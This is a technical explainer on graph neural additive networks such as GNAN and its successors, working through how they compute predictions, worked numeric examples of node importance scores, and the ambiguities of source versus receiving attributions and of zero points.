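# Additive graph networks: importance scores for nodes, graphs and subsets, and what fine-grained explanations cost

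## What is an additive model, and why use one on graphs?

An additive graph network is a neural network that takes a graph as input and makes its prediction by adding up separate terms, each belonging to one part of the input. Depending on the design, a part may be a feature, a node, a whole graph or a group of graphs. Because the prediction is a sum, the terms show how much each part added to it. This amount is the part's importance score, or contribution. *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach, 2024) introduced GNAN, the model on which the later ones build, by adapting a statistical method from the 1980s to graphs. Most other neural networks for graphs don't provide such scores because of how they combine information from different nodes.

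### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join some of them. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges; in a social network, the nodes are users. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, which might encode an atom's type. In a node-level task, a model predicts a property of one node, such as whether a user is a person or a bot. In a graph-level task, it predicts a property of the whole graph, such as how toxic a molecule is.

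The usual method for both tasks is message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave it a general definition that covered at least eight existing models. Every node v starts with a vector of numbers h_v, which the network takes from the node's features. In each round the node adds up messages from its neighbours and then updates its own vector:

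m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), summed over the neighbours w of v

h_v ← U(h_v, m_v)

Here e_vw describes the edge between v and w, such as the type of bond, and M and U are learned functions. After the last round, a third function, the readout, turns all the node vectors into one prediction for the graph. On QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules, Gilmer and colleagues matched the simulated values of 11 of 13 chemical properties to within "chemical accuracy", a target error chemists have agreed on.

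A graph convolutional network is a common, simple type of graph neural network in which the message step is an average. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) breaks each round into three operations: averaging each node's features with its neighbours', multiplying the result by learned weights, and applying a non-linear function, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

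Two such rounds are enough to make a node's share of the output ambiguous. For example, a graph has three nodes in a row, A–B–C, with one feature each, and the model has no learned weights. Each round replaces every node's value with the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values, then applies ReLU. The prediction is B's value after the second round, and B's input feature is always zero.

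| Feature of A | Feature of C | A, B, C after round one | B after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 9, 6, 0 | 5 |
| 0 | −18 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 18 | −18 | 9, 0, 0 | 3 |

A alone produces 5, C alone produces 0, and the two together produce 3. One could say that A contributed 5 and C took away 2, or that A contributed 3 and C nothing. The first answer comes from adding A before C, the second from adding C before A, and nothing in the network favours either order. Without the ReLU the problem disappears: B's final value is then 5/18 of A's feature plus 4/9 of B's plus 5/18 of C's, so A's 18 is worth exactly 5 whatever C holds. The damage comes from the ReLU between the two averaging steps. (The one at the very end changes nothing here, since its inputs are never negative.)

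Wu and colleagues removed the ReLUs between rounds of message passing, which reduces the model to a fixed smoothing of the features followed by logistic regression. Accuracy barely fell on many tasks, so mixing features does not always help much. But the reduced model is linear, so each feature's contribution must be proportional to its value. Additive graph networks try to keep the sum of separate contributions while letting each one follow a curve.

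### Explaining afterwards, or by design

The alternative is to explain a finished model with a separate, post-hoc method. For graph networks, the explanation is usually a small subgraph. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe one such method, which searches for the subgraph and node features that share the most information with the prediction. Interpretability by design means restricting the form of the model so that people can read its own computation.

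Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions in areas such as criminal justice and medicine call for models that are interpretable by design. She reasons that a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always agreed with the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who faces a single decision cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

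An explanation can also match a model's outputs without describing how the model computes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a rule based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model doesn't use race.

Rudin's remaining premise is that transparent models are often nearly as accurate as black boxes, at least where the data are structured and the features meaningful. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use, needs more than 130 inputs, but a three-rule model based on age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. She therefore suggests a possible mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an equally good interpretable model exists.

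The point about race is hard to dispute. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than Rudin takes it to be, since an explanation that holds for a known range of inputs is still useful within that range. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue roughly this when they call for grading faithfulness by degree instead of judging it yes or no. The premise about accuracy is empirical, and it is harder to defend for graphs than for tables. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, found that black-box graph networks still outperformed their additive model on most real-world benchmarks. Rudin's mandate would not apply where that gap is real.

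The label "interpretable by design" also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point with attention weights, which many researchers took for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several graph networks that output their own explanations and found limitations in both the models and the metrics. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues extend the warning to networks that compare the input with learned prototypes and to networks in which a detector passes a small subgraph to a classifier. An additive model supports a narrower claim, that its terms sum to its output, which a reader can check by adding them up.

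### From linear to neural additive models

A linear model for features x_1, …, x_d computes σ(Σ w_k x_k), where each w_k is a learned weight and σ is a fixed final function. For yes-or-no questions, σ is usually the sigmoid, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. For numerical predictions, σ returns the sum unchanged. Each term w_k x_k depends on one feature, so the linear model is already additive. Its weakness is that each feature can only have a straight-line effect on the sum.

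Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced the straight lines with smooth curves estimated from the data. The model becomes σ(Σ f_k(x_k)), usually with a constant added inside the brackets. Each f_k, called a shape function, is learned and turns one feature into its term in the sum. It can bend, level off or change direction, unlike the straight line that a weight produces.

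A neural additive model uses a small neural network for each shape function. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) trains all these networks together, but each one receives a single feature. One reason for using neural networks was that smooth curves tend to miss sudden jumps in real data. On Californian house prices, the learned curve for longitude jumps around San Francisco and Los Angeles. Plotting each shape function f_k against its feature shows the complete model.

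Suppose that such a model predicts a patient's risk of some complication from age and resting heart rate, with a constant of −2. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is what a real model would do:

| Patient | Constant | Age term | Heart-rate term | Sum | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 70, 110 beats | −2.0 | +1.2 | +0.8 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Age 70, 65 beats | −2.0 | +1.2 | −0.5 | −1.3 | 21% |
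| Age 30, 110 beats | −2.0 | −1.0 | +0.8 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Age 30, 65 beats | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 3% |

Each row fully explains its prediction. The faster heartbeat adds 1.3 to the sum at either age, but this raises the probability by 29 percentage points for the older patient and 7 for the younger one, because the model adds the terms before applying the sigmoid. The heart-rate curve could also rise again at 40 beats, so that both extremes count as risky, and the table would be just as easy to read.

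However, the scores need a zero point. Adding 1 to every age term and subtracting 1 from every heart-rate term would leave all four predictions unchanged but change every explanation. Agarwal and colleagues remove this ambiguity by shifting each curve so that it averages zero over the training data, and adding a single constant to make up the difference. A heart-rate term of +0.8 then means that heart rate contributes 0.8 more to that prediction than it does on average.

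The restriction reduces accuracy more on some data than on others. On the house prices, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.728 for linear regression, 0.562 for the neural additive model and 0.492 for an unrestricted deep network. The additive model thus closed about 70% of the gap between linear regression and the deep network. On a set of credit scores, it closed more than 80%. The remaining gap presumably comes from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. This fits *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), which describes additive models as weak on data where high-order interactions dominate but still competitive on tables, especially small ones. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. The best methods for numerical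 prediction were explainable boosting machines, which are additive models with curves built from decision trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas.

### Judging explanations and predictions

Granularity is the size of the smallest part of the input that has its own importance score. A model that scores single nodes is more fine-grained than one that scores only whole graphs. A model's expressivity is the set of functions it can represent. Model A is strictly more expressive than model B if it can represent every function B can and at least one that B can't. Generalized additive models are strictly more expressive than linear ones because they allow curves as well as straight lines.

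An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes, and plausible if it agrees with the pattern that people know, or believe, to be the true reason for the label. It can be one without the other. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment. An explanation that pointed to this word would be faithful but medically absurd, while one that highlighted the patient's lungs would look sensible but hide the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case for a judge who relies on a risk prediction.

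Graph researchers often measure plausibility on data where the correct explanation is known. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compares the extracted explanation with a ground-truth pattern that an accurate network should have learned. This test is fair only if the network did learn that pattern. If the network used a different pattern to reach the right label, even a perfectly faithful explanation would score badly.

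Three metrics describe how good the predictions themselves are:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how many of the cases that the model flags are truly positive as the threshold drops and it finds more of the positives; guessing gives the share of positives in the data.
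- Mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and true values, and lower is better.

The chance-level AUPRC depends on the share of positive cases. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, put it at 0.5 for balanced classes and 0.09 with ten negatives for every positive. Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues (2025), in *SuperMAN*, report AUPRC for two medical tasks: predicting whether a stay in intensive care will exceed 72 hours, where about 93% of cases are positive, and predicting Crohn's disease, where half are. An AUPRC of 0.93 would be roughly chance level in the first task and a strong result in the second. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that correcting any ranking mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, whereas AUPRC rises more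 when the mistake is among the highest-scoring cases.

### Exact scores and mixing

In the patient example, a fast heartbeat adds 1.3 whether the patient is 30 or 70. If it were dangerous only for older patients, separate curves for age and heart rate could not represent that. The model would need a single term that depends on both features together.

*SuperMAN* takes a set of graphs as input, for example one for each type of blood test in a patient's record, and lets the designer choose which graphs to group into subsets. The network mixes graphs non-linearly within a subset and only adds the results across subsets. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that grouping graphs makes the model strictly more expressive, but they note that a node's score is valid only if its graph is alone in its subset. Otherwise, the subset receives one joint score.

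A part of the input has its own exact score only if the model does not mix it non-linearly with other parts. This mixing lets a model represent interactions between parts. In the three-node network, nodes A and C have an exact joint score of 3, but neither has a score of its own.

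## How does a graph neural additive network compute a prediction?

A graph neural additive network (GNAN) applies its non-linear functions to single numbers, then combines information from different nodes by weighted addition. Until the final squashing function, this avoids the problem in the three-node network above, where a ReLU acted on values that already mixed several nodes. The model has a shape function for each feature (f_1 to f_d) and a distance function (ρ) that sets how much one node's features count for another node. Each function is a small neural network that takes in one number, as in a neural additive model.

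### From features to an output

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues define the distance between two nodes as the number of edges on the shortest path between them. A node is at distance 0 from itself, and the distance is infinite if no path exists. For each node i, the model then takes these steps:

1. It passes each feature of every node j through the shape function for that feature, so the value x_jk becomes f_k(x_jk).
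2. It converts the distance from j to i into 1/(1 + distance) and passes the result through ρ.
3. It divides this weight by n_ij, the number of nodes that are exactly as far from i as j is.
4. It multiplies each weight by the matching f_k(x_jk) and adds up the products over all nodes j, including i itself.

The result is one sum per feature. Together the d sums form node i's representation, h_i:

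[h_i]_k = Σ_j (1/n_ij) · ρ(1/(1 + dist(j, i))) · f_k(x_jk)

For a node-level task, the model adds up the d entries of h_i and applies the final function σ. For a graph-level task, it adds up the entries of all nodes' representations before applying σ:

output = σ(Σ_i Σ_k [h_i]_k)

Step 2 converts distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and an infinite distance into 0, so the input to ρ is always between 0 and 1. Long distances become nearly equal after conversion. For example, nine and ten edges become 0.100 and 0.091, so a smooth ρ will give them almost the same value. The design doesn't require ρ to be positive, to shrink with distance or to be zero for unconnected nodes, so training determines whether it has any of these properties.

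Because of the division in step 3, the model averages f_k over the nodes at each distance, multiplies each average by ρ and adds up the results. A node with a hundred neighbours therefore doesn't receive a hundred times as much from them as a node with one. When Bechler-Speicher and colleagues removed the division, the training loss became far larger and the model needed more passes through the data, so its accuracy was lower within their limit of 1,000 passes. This is evidence that the division speeds up training, but the undivided model might have been just as accurate with longer training.

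A message-passing network needs ten rounds to carry information across ten edges. GNAN does it in one step because every node receives information directly from every other node.

### A worked example

Take a path of three nodes, a–b–c, with one feature. Suppose that the shape function gives f(a) = 1, f(b) = 0 and f(c) = 1, and that ρ equals 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1, 0.2 at distance 2, and 0 when no path exists. Each cell below shows the weight times the value of f:

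| Receiving node | From a | From b | From c | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 |
| b | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.2 |

Node b has two neighbours, which share the weight of 0.5, so each gets 0.25. Node a's only neighbour, b, gets the full 0.5. The weight from a to b is therefore half the weight from b to a, although the distance is the same. Without the division, b's representation would be 1.0 instead of 0.5.

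The three representations add up to 2.9. For a numerical prediction, this is the output. For a yes-or-no question, the sigmoid turns it into a probability of about 95%. With a second feature, the model would compute another table with the same weights but different values of f, and add that table's total to 2.9.

Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach have since revised their paper and retitled it *The Interpretable and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*. The formulas for the prediction are the same as in the published version. The substantive change is to the formula for a node's importance, which now adds up a column of this table instead of a row.

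The graph affects the weights only through the distances between its nodes. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of two six-node graphs, one with triangles and one without. In both, every node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance 2. If the nodes have the same features, GNAN gives both graphs the same output, whatever ρ and shape functions it has learned.

### Several classes and other variants

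To choose among C classes, GNAN computes C sums instead of one. The shape functions and ρ each return C numbers, one per class, and the model multiplies ρ's weight for each class only by the feature terms for that class. A softmax function then turns the sums into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every sum leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reader can learn little from one class's curve without comparing it with the curves for the other classes.

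In the standard model, all features share the same ρ. If the weight halves from distance 0 to distance 1, it halves for every feature. The model therefore cannot let nitrogen affect only its direct neighbours in a molecule while chlorine affects more distant atoms. A separate function ρ_k for each feature would allow this. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe this variant as a way to increase the model's capacity but leave it to future work. Its output would still be a sum of separate terms, but a reader would have up to twice as many curves to inspect.

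Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also tried another extension for graph-level tasks, in which a second set of shape functions transforms each feature's total before the model adds the totals together. This makes the model harder to interpret, because the product of ρ and f_k then passes through another curve before reaching the output. They report that it didn't improve performance. Another variant, M-GNAN, lets a shape function take several features at once. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used graph-learning library, includes an implementation in *torch_geometric.contrib*, its staging area for experimental code.

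### Reading the Mutagenicity model

A trained GNAN consists entirely of functions of one number, so anyone can plot it in full. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues do this for Mutagenicity, a collection of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause genetic mutations. Each atom has 14 features, one for each type of atom. The feature for the atom's own type is 1 and the rest are 0.

Each shape function therefore needs only two values, f_k(0) and f_k(1). Bechler-Speicher and colleagues add up all the f_k(0) into a bias of −5.6672 and express each f_k(1) as its difference from f_k(0). A reader can then calculate any prediction by hand from the bias, the curve of ρ and one bar for each atom type. In the paper's plots, ρ falls with distance. Calcium, sodium and lithium push a prediction towards "mutagenic", while nitrogen and phosphorus push it slightly the other way.

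The bias is part of every atom's feature term, so the model multiplies it by the distance weights and adds it for every pair of atoms, whereas an ordinary additive model adds a constant only once. With the weights from the a–b–c example, which total 4.9, the bias contributes 4.9 × −5.6672, or about −27.8, to the prediction for a three-atom molecule. Adding −5.6672 once at the end would give a very different prediction. Because the bias is weighted this way, the number of atoms and the distances between them affect the output whatever the atom types are.

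Like the age and heart-rate terms in the patient example, the bars have no fixed zero point. Since every atom has exactly one type, adding 1 to all 14 bars and subtracting 1 from the bias would leave every prediction unchanged, but would turn a bar of −0.3 into +0.7. Only the differences between bars are fixed. We can safely conclude from the plot that the model treats nitrogen as less mutagenic than calcium, but not that nitrogen protects against mutations.

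The scale of the bars and of ρ is also ambiguous. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues note that multiplying every shape function by some number and dividing ρ by the same number changes both plots but no prediction, so only the product of ρ and f_k has a definite size. If the number is negative, both plots also flip their signs.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also plot this product as a heatmap, with a row for each atom type and a column for each distance. Positive cells are green and negative ones are red. The calcium cells at distances 0 and 1 are both positive, and show what a calcium atom adds to its own representation and to a neighbour's. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe each cell as the exact contribution of a feature at that distance, but this holds for a single atom only if no other atom is equally far away. If one of an atom's three neighbours is calcium, that calcium atom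 contributes a third of the value in calcium's distance-1 cell.

All atom types share the same ρ, so every row of the heatmap is a multiple of the same pattern. The heatmap therefore adds no information to the bars and the curve. It is still the better plot to read because the rescaling problem doesn't affect it.

These plots are global explanations, which describe the whole model. For a local explanation, which describes one prediction, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues draw a molecule and scale the area of each atom by its importance. A ring of carbon atoms stands out in one drawing, and a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens) stands out in another. Chemists know that both cause mutations.

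### Reading the PubMed model

PubMed is a single network of 19,717 papers on diabetes, joined by 44,338 citation links. The task is to classify each paper as being about type 1, type 2 or gestational diabetes. Each paper's features are its scores for 500 words, and a word's score is higher if it is frequent in that paper and rare in the others. Every shape function has three curves, one for each class, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues draw them in one plot for comparison.

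The three curves for ρ are largest at short distances, so a paper's own words and those of nearby papers in the network matter most. As the distance grows, the weight approaches zero for type 2 diabetes but becomes negative for the other two classes. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude that the model uses only the local neighbourhood, which seems too strong for these two classes. But the negative weights may do little to distinguish one paper from another. At many of the longer distances, the model averages over many papers, and these averages probably differ little from node to node. The negative weights would then mainly subtract about the same amount from every paper's score for the class.

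*Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (2026) uses ρ similarly. It uses GNAN mainly to find out how much a node's estimate depends on nearby parts of the electricity grid and how much on distant ones.

The curves for "diet" and for the word stem "hepat" both rise and fall. For "insulin", values near zero give little information about the class, but the word has a larger effect as it becomes more frequent, and it affects the prediction for gestational diabetes differently from those for the other two types.

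Bechler-Speicher and colleagues read the heatmaps for the word "children" as showing that papers on type 1 diabetes, and papers related to them, seldom mention children, whereas papers on gestational diabetes often do. Reddy, Saketh and Chandran, in *Interpretable and Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features*, trained a different additive model, G-NAMRFF, on the same dataset and found that "children" instead counted most strongly towards type 1. They consider this medically sensible, since type 1 diabetes often affects children.

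Each reading may be correct for its own model. The models combine information from neighbouring papers in different ways, and a model can divide the effect of words that tend to occur together in more than one way without changing its predictions much. Counting how often the word appears in each class would show which reading fits the data better. Either way, a plausible medical explanation for a curve is weak evidence that the model has found the real pattern.

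The number of plots also matters. The Mutagenicity model fits in one figure. The PubMed model has 500 shape functions with three curves each, and although a person could inspect all 1,500 curves, few would. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues show nine of the words in their main figure.

### Finding and correcting a wrong rule

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest that users can debug a model by comparing its plots with what they already know. In their hypothetical example, chemists who knew that calcium made molecules less mutagenic would see from the green cells that the model had learned the opposite, and could correct it. They could also train several models and, among those with similar accuracy, choose one whose plots agree with established chemistry.

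The user decides how to make the correction, but the model's structure allows a simple way. Calcium affects the prediction only through its own shape function, so the user can replace that one value. Suppose node a in the path is a calcium atom, node c is an atom of another type, and the user lowers f(a) from 1 to −1. The representations of a, b and c become −0.8, 0 and 0.8, the output falls from 2.9 to 0, and the predicted probability drops from 95% to 50%. Predictions for molecules without calcium do not change. A message-passing network has no comparable number to edit, because its learned weights act on mixtures of features and nodes.

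An edit like this can still make the model worse. If calcium often occurs with a harmful group of atoms, the model may have assigned part of the group's effect to calcium, and the edit removes that part. It is safer to hold the calcium value fixed, or at least its sign relative to another atom type, retrain the other functions so they can adjust, and then check accuracy on molecules the model hasn't seen.

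Resampling can also show how firmly the data support a value. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recompute ρ for Mutagenicity on 200 random resamples and plot the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure would work for the bars. A wide range for calcium would suggest that the model was trained on too few examples to learn a rule, so chemical knowledge should count for more than the bar.

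Nitrogen is a more realistic test than calcium. Its low bar looks wrong because nitro groups cause mutations, and Reddy and colleagues found nitrogen among the atoms that counted most strongly towards mutagenicity in their model. But raising the bar might not be the right correction, because GNAN uses the same value for nitrogen in nitro groups and for harmless nitrogen atoms, and the oxygens in a nitro group have their own bar. Adding a feature that marks nitrogen atoms in nitro groups would probably be better. A chemist can notice the problem in the plot but still has to work out whether the learned value or the choice of features is at fault.

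### The cost of all-pairs distances

GNAN needs the distance between every pair of nodes. Finding the distances from one node takes a number of steps proportional to N + E, where N is the number of nodes and E the number of edges, as Reddy and colleagues point out. Repeating this for every node takes on the order of N(N + E) steps, which grows with the square of the graph's size if the number of edges per node stays about the same. The distances don't change during training, so the model needs to find them only once. The distance weights also have to go somewhere, and the simplest place is an N × N table:

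| Graph | Nodes | Pairs | Memory at 4 bytes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Mutagenicity molecule | 30 | 900 | 4 kilobytes |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 389 million | 1.6 gigabytes |
| ogb-arxiv, a larger citation network | 169,343 | 28.7 billion | 115 gigabytes |

Storing the table takes very little memory for molecules but can take too much for large networks, especially as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe an implementation with a separate table for each class, and ogb-arxiv has 40 classes. They still report results for ogb-arxiv, and they ran all their experiments on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so they must have processed the table in pieces or avoided storing it in full.

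The shape functions can be just as computationally demanding. Reddy and colleagues calculate that, with d features and networks of L layers of H units each, GNAN has (d + 1)(H²(L − 1) + (L + 2)H + 1) learned parameters. With 100 features, five layers and 64 units, this is about 1.7 million, compared with about 10,000 for G-NAMRFF. In their tests, GNAN took 10 to 100 times as long as G-NAMRFF per pass through the data, even with 32 units per layer. With 64 units, it could run out of memory on PubMed and Citeseer, another citation network.

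For a graph with few nodes and many features, such as Citeseer, the shape functions are the likelier bottleneck. Citeseer has only 3,327 nodes, so its distance table would take 44 megabytes per class, too little to explain the failure. But each of its 3,703 features has its own network, and training normally stores the intermediate values of every network for every node. At 64 units, that comes to about 3 gigabytes per layer. Reddy and colleagues had an interest in showing that GNAN is slow. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues did train it on both datasets, so the exact limits depend on the implementation.

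Several methods can reduce the computation and memory required. Distances in GNAN are whole numbers, so a program can evaluate ρ once for each distinct distance and reuse the result for every pair of nodes that far apart. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026), which extends the approach to graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes, suggests approximating the table of distances from a small part of it. This saves memory, but the approximate distances may differ from the real ones, and ρ would then no longer show exactly how the model treats a node two or three edges away. G-NAMRFF needs no table because it combines features only from nodes within a fixed number of edges, at most seven in the experiments by Reddy and colleagues.

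## What does a node's importance score measure?

The table for the path a–b–c has nine cells, one for each pair of a sending and a receiving node, which together make up the output of 2.9. Each cell has a clear meaning; for example, 0.25 is what node a's feature adds to the representation of node b. But an average Mutagenicity molecule has 30 atoms, so its table has 900 cells, and getting one number per atom requires deciding whether to credit each cell to the sender or the receiver.

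### What a node sends and what it receives

Let w_ij be the weight of node j in node i's representation, which is ρ's value divided by n_ij. Let F_j be the sum of node j's feature terms, f_1(x_j1) + … + f_d(x_jd). The output before σ is the sum of w_ij · F_j over all pairs of nodes. Crediting the sender gives a node's source score, and crediting the receiver gives its receiving score:

source score of j = F_j · Σ_i w_ij

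receiving score of i = Σ_j w_ij · F_j

In the table for a–b–c, these are the column totals and the row totals:

| Node | F | Source score | Receiving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.45 | 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| b | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| c | 1 | 0.2 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.45 | 0.2 + 0 + 1 = 1.2 |
| Total | | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Both divisions add up exactly to the output, and so does splitting every cell evenly between sender and receiver, which gives 1.325, 0.25 and 1.325. Exactness therefore can't be a reason to prefer one division over another.

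The scores measure the effects of different changes to the model's input or computation. Setting node a's feature terms to zero without changing the graph would lower the output by 1.45, node a's source score. Deleting the node is a different change because it can also alter the distances between other nodes. Leaving node a's representation out of the final sum, while still letting its features reach b and c, would lower the output by 1.2, node a's receiving score. A chemist who asks how much an atom adds to a molecule's predicted toxicity presumably wants the source score.

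The problem mostly disappears in node-level tasks. The prediction for a node uses only that node's row, so the node's receiving score is the whole output before σ, and each cell in the row is one sender's exact contribution.

### Which papers use which score

The published GNAN paper gives a source-score formula for a single feature of a node but a receiving-score formula for the node as a whole. These formulas are inconsistent. The path a–b–c has only one feature, so a node's feature score and total score should be equal, but node a gets 1.45 from one formula and 1.2 from the other, and node b gets 0 and 0.5.

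The node importance function in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.nn.models.mgnan* computes a source score by adding up the weights over all receivers and multiplying the total by the sender's feature terms. The function's description cites equation 3 of the GNAN paper, but in the published paper that equation gives a receiving score.

*Ex-GraphRAG* (Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026) also uses source scores. The system answers questions by retrieving part of a knowledge graph (a network of entities and the relations between them), encoding it with M-GNAN and passing the result to a language model. *SuperMAN* (Bechler-Speicher and colleagues) instead uses a receiving score, which defines a node's contribution as everything that arrives at it.

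### Are node scores "blurred"?

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, who introduced an additive model called AMIGA in October 2026, object that GNAN's node scores are "blurred". Their example has two connected nodes, u and v. The feature terms of u add up to 1 and those of v to 0, and ρ is 1 from a node to itself and 0.5 between neighbours. GNAN scores u at 1 and v at 0.5, although v's own features contribute nothing.

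This is correct for receiving scores, which Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues took from the published formula. Node b in the path has the same problem. With source scores, however, u gets 1.5 and v gets 0. A node whose feature terms add up to zero has a source score of zero, regardless of its neighbours.

Source scores still depend on more than the node's own features. They multiply F_j by the node's total weight across the graph, which we can call its reach. In the path, the reach of a, b and c is 1.45, 2 and 1.45, so if all three nodes had the same features, b would have the highest score because it is in the middle. With the same ρ, a hub joined to ten otherwise unconnected nodes has a reach of 6, while each of the ten has a reach of only 1.25. GNAN's division by n_ij limits how much a node receives from its neighbours, but not how much it sends. Each outer node has only one neighbour,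 so the hub counts for the full 0.5 in all ten representations.

The explanation is correct here, since changing the hub's features does change the output 4.8 times as much as the same change in an outer node. But a high score doesn't show that the hub's features are unusual. Reporting F_j and the reach separately would show how each contributes to the score, though it would add one number per node.

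Receiving scores are riskier where readers interpret them as source scores. In SuperMAN's blood-test graphs, each node is a single measurement, and ρ depends on the time between measurements. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues draw each measurement as a circle whose size is its "exact" contribution, and suggest that large circles can reveal critical phases of a disease. Suppose that a patient has an abnormal result in January followed by two normal ones, and that ρ is 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for gaps of zero, one and two months:

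| Test | F | Source score | Receiving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| February | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| March | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The receiving scores make all three tests look important, although only January's result was abnormal. If all three results were equally abnormal, the receiving scores would be 1.0, 1.8 and 2.4, as if the disease were getting worse. SuperMAN doesn't divide by n_ij, so later tests in a long record can collect more and more from earlier ones. This example assumes that later tests don't affect earlier ones, but the paper's definition sets the time difference to 0 where no path exists. Read literally, that would make a later test count towards an earlier one as much as the earlier test counts towards itself. Similarly, in the paper's drawings of how fake news spreads, a user's circle may be large because of the article or the people who shared it earlier.

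Changing the direction of summing doesn't help for G-NAMRFF, because this model mixes each feature with its values at nearby nodes before applying the shape function. As with the ReLU in the three-node network, there is generally no exact way to divide the result among the senders. Reddy and colleagues report that hydrogen and oxygen atoms bonded to nitrogen contribute strongly to a prediction of "mutagenic", while hydrogen atoms on carbon rings matter much less. This fits what chemists know about nitro and amino groups. But a hydrogen atom next to a nitrogen atom has some nitrogen in its mixed features, so it could get a high score even if the model had learned nothing about hydrogen.

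### Scale and zero point

Doubling f and halving ρ changes both plots but no prediction. It also leaves both kinds of node score unchanged, because every cell in the table stays the same. If one model's ρ looks twice as strong as another's, its shape functions may just be half as large.

This also affects the 95% range that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues draw around ρ for Mutagenicity. If they trained a new model on each of the 200 resamples, some of the spread may come from arbitrary differences in scale. Dividing each ρ by its value at distance 0 before comparing them would remove those differences, as long as that value is not close to zero.

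The zero point is a bigger problem because it changes the scores themselves. Moving a constant from one shape function to another changes the features' scores but not the node's total. The node's total changes when the reader chooses a different value of F to count as neutral. Suppose that F averages 0.5 over the training data. Measured from that average, the three nodes have values of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The weights add up to 4.9, so the average itself accounts for 0.5 × 4.9 = 2.45 of the output, and the nodes share the remaining 0.45:

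| Score | a | b | c | Not assigned to any node | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, F measured from 0 | 1.45 | 0 | 1.45 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Receiving, F measured from 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Source, F measured from 0.5 | 0.725 | −1 | 0.725 | 2.45 | 2.9 |
| Receiving, F measured from 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.35 | 2.45 | 2.9 |

Node b has no importance in the first row and the most in the third, although the model and the input are the same. This also qualifies the blurring objection, because a node has "no contribution of its own" only relative to some zero point.

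In the Mutagenicity model, every atom's F includes the bias of −5.6672. Taken literally, the formula behind the drawings of molecules includes it too, so each atom's score contains −5.6672 times a sum of distance weights. If the bars for the atom types are small in comparison, an atom's area in the drawing mainly shows its position in the molecule. The area also can't show whether the score is positive or negative.

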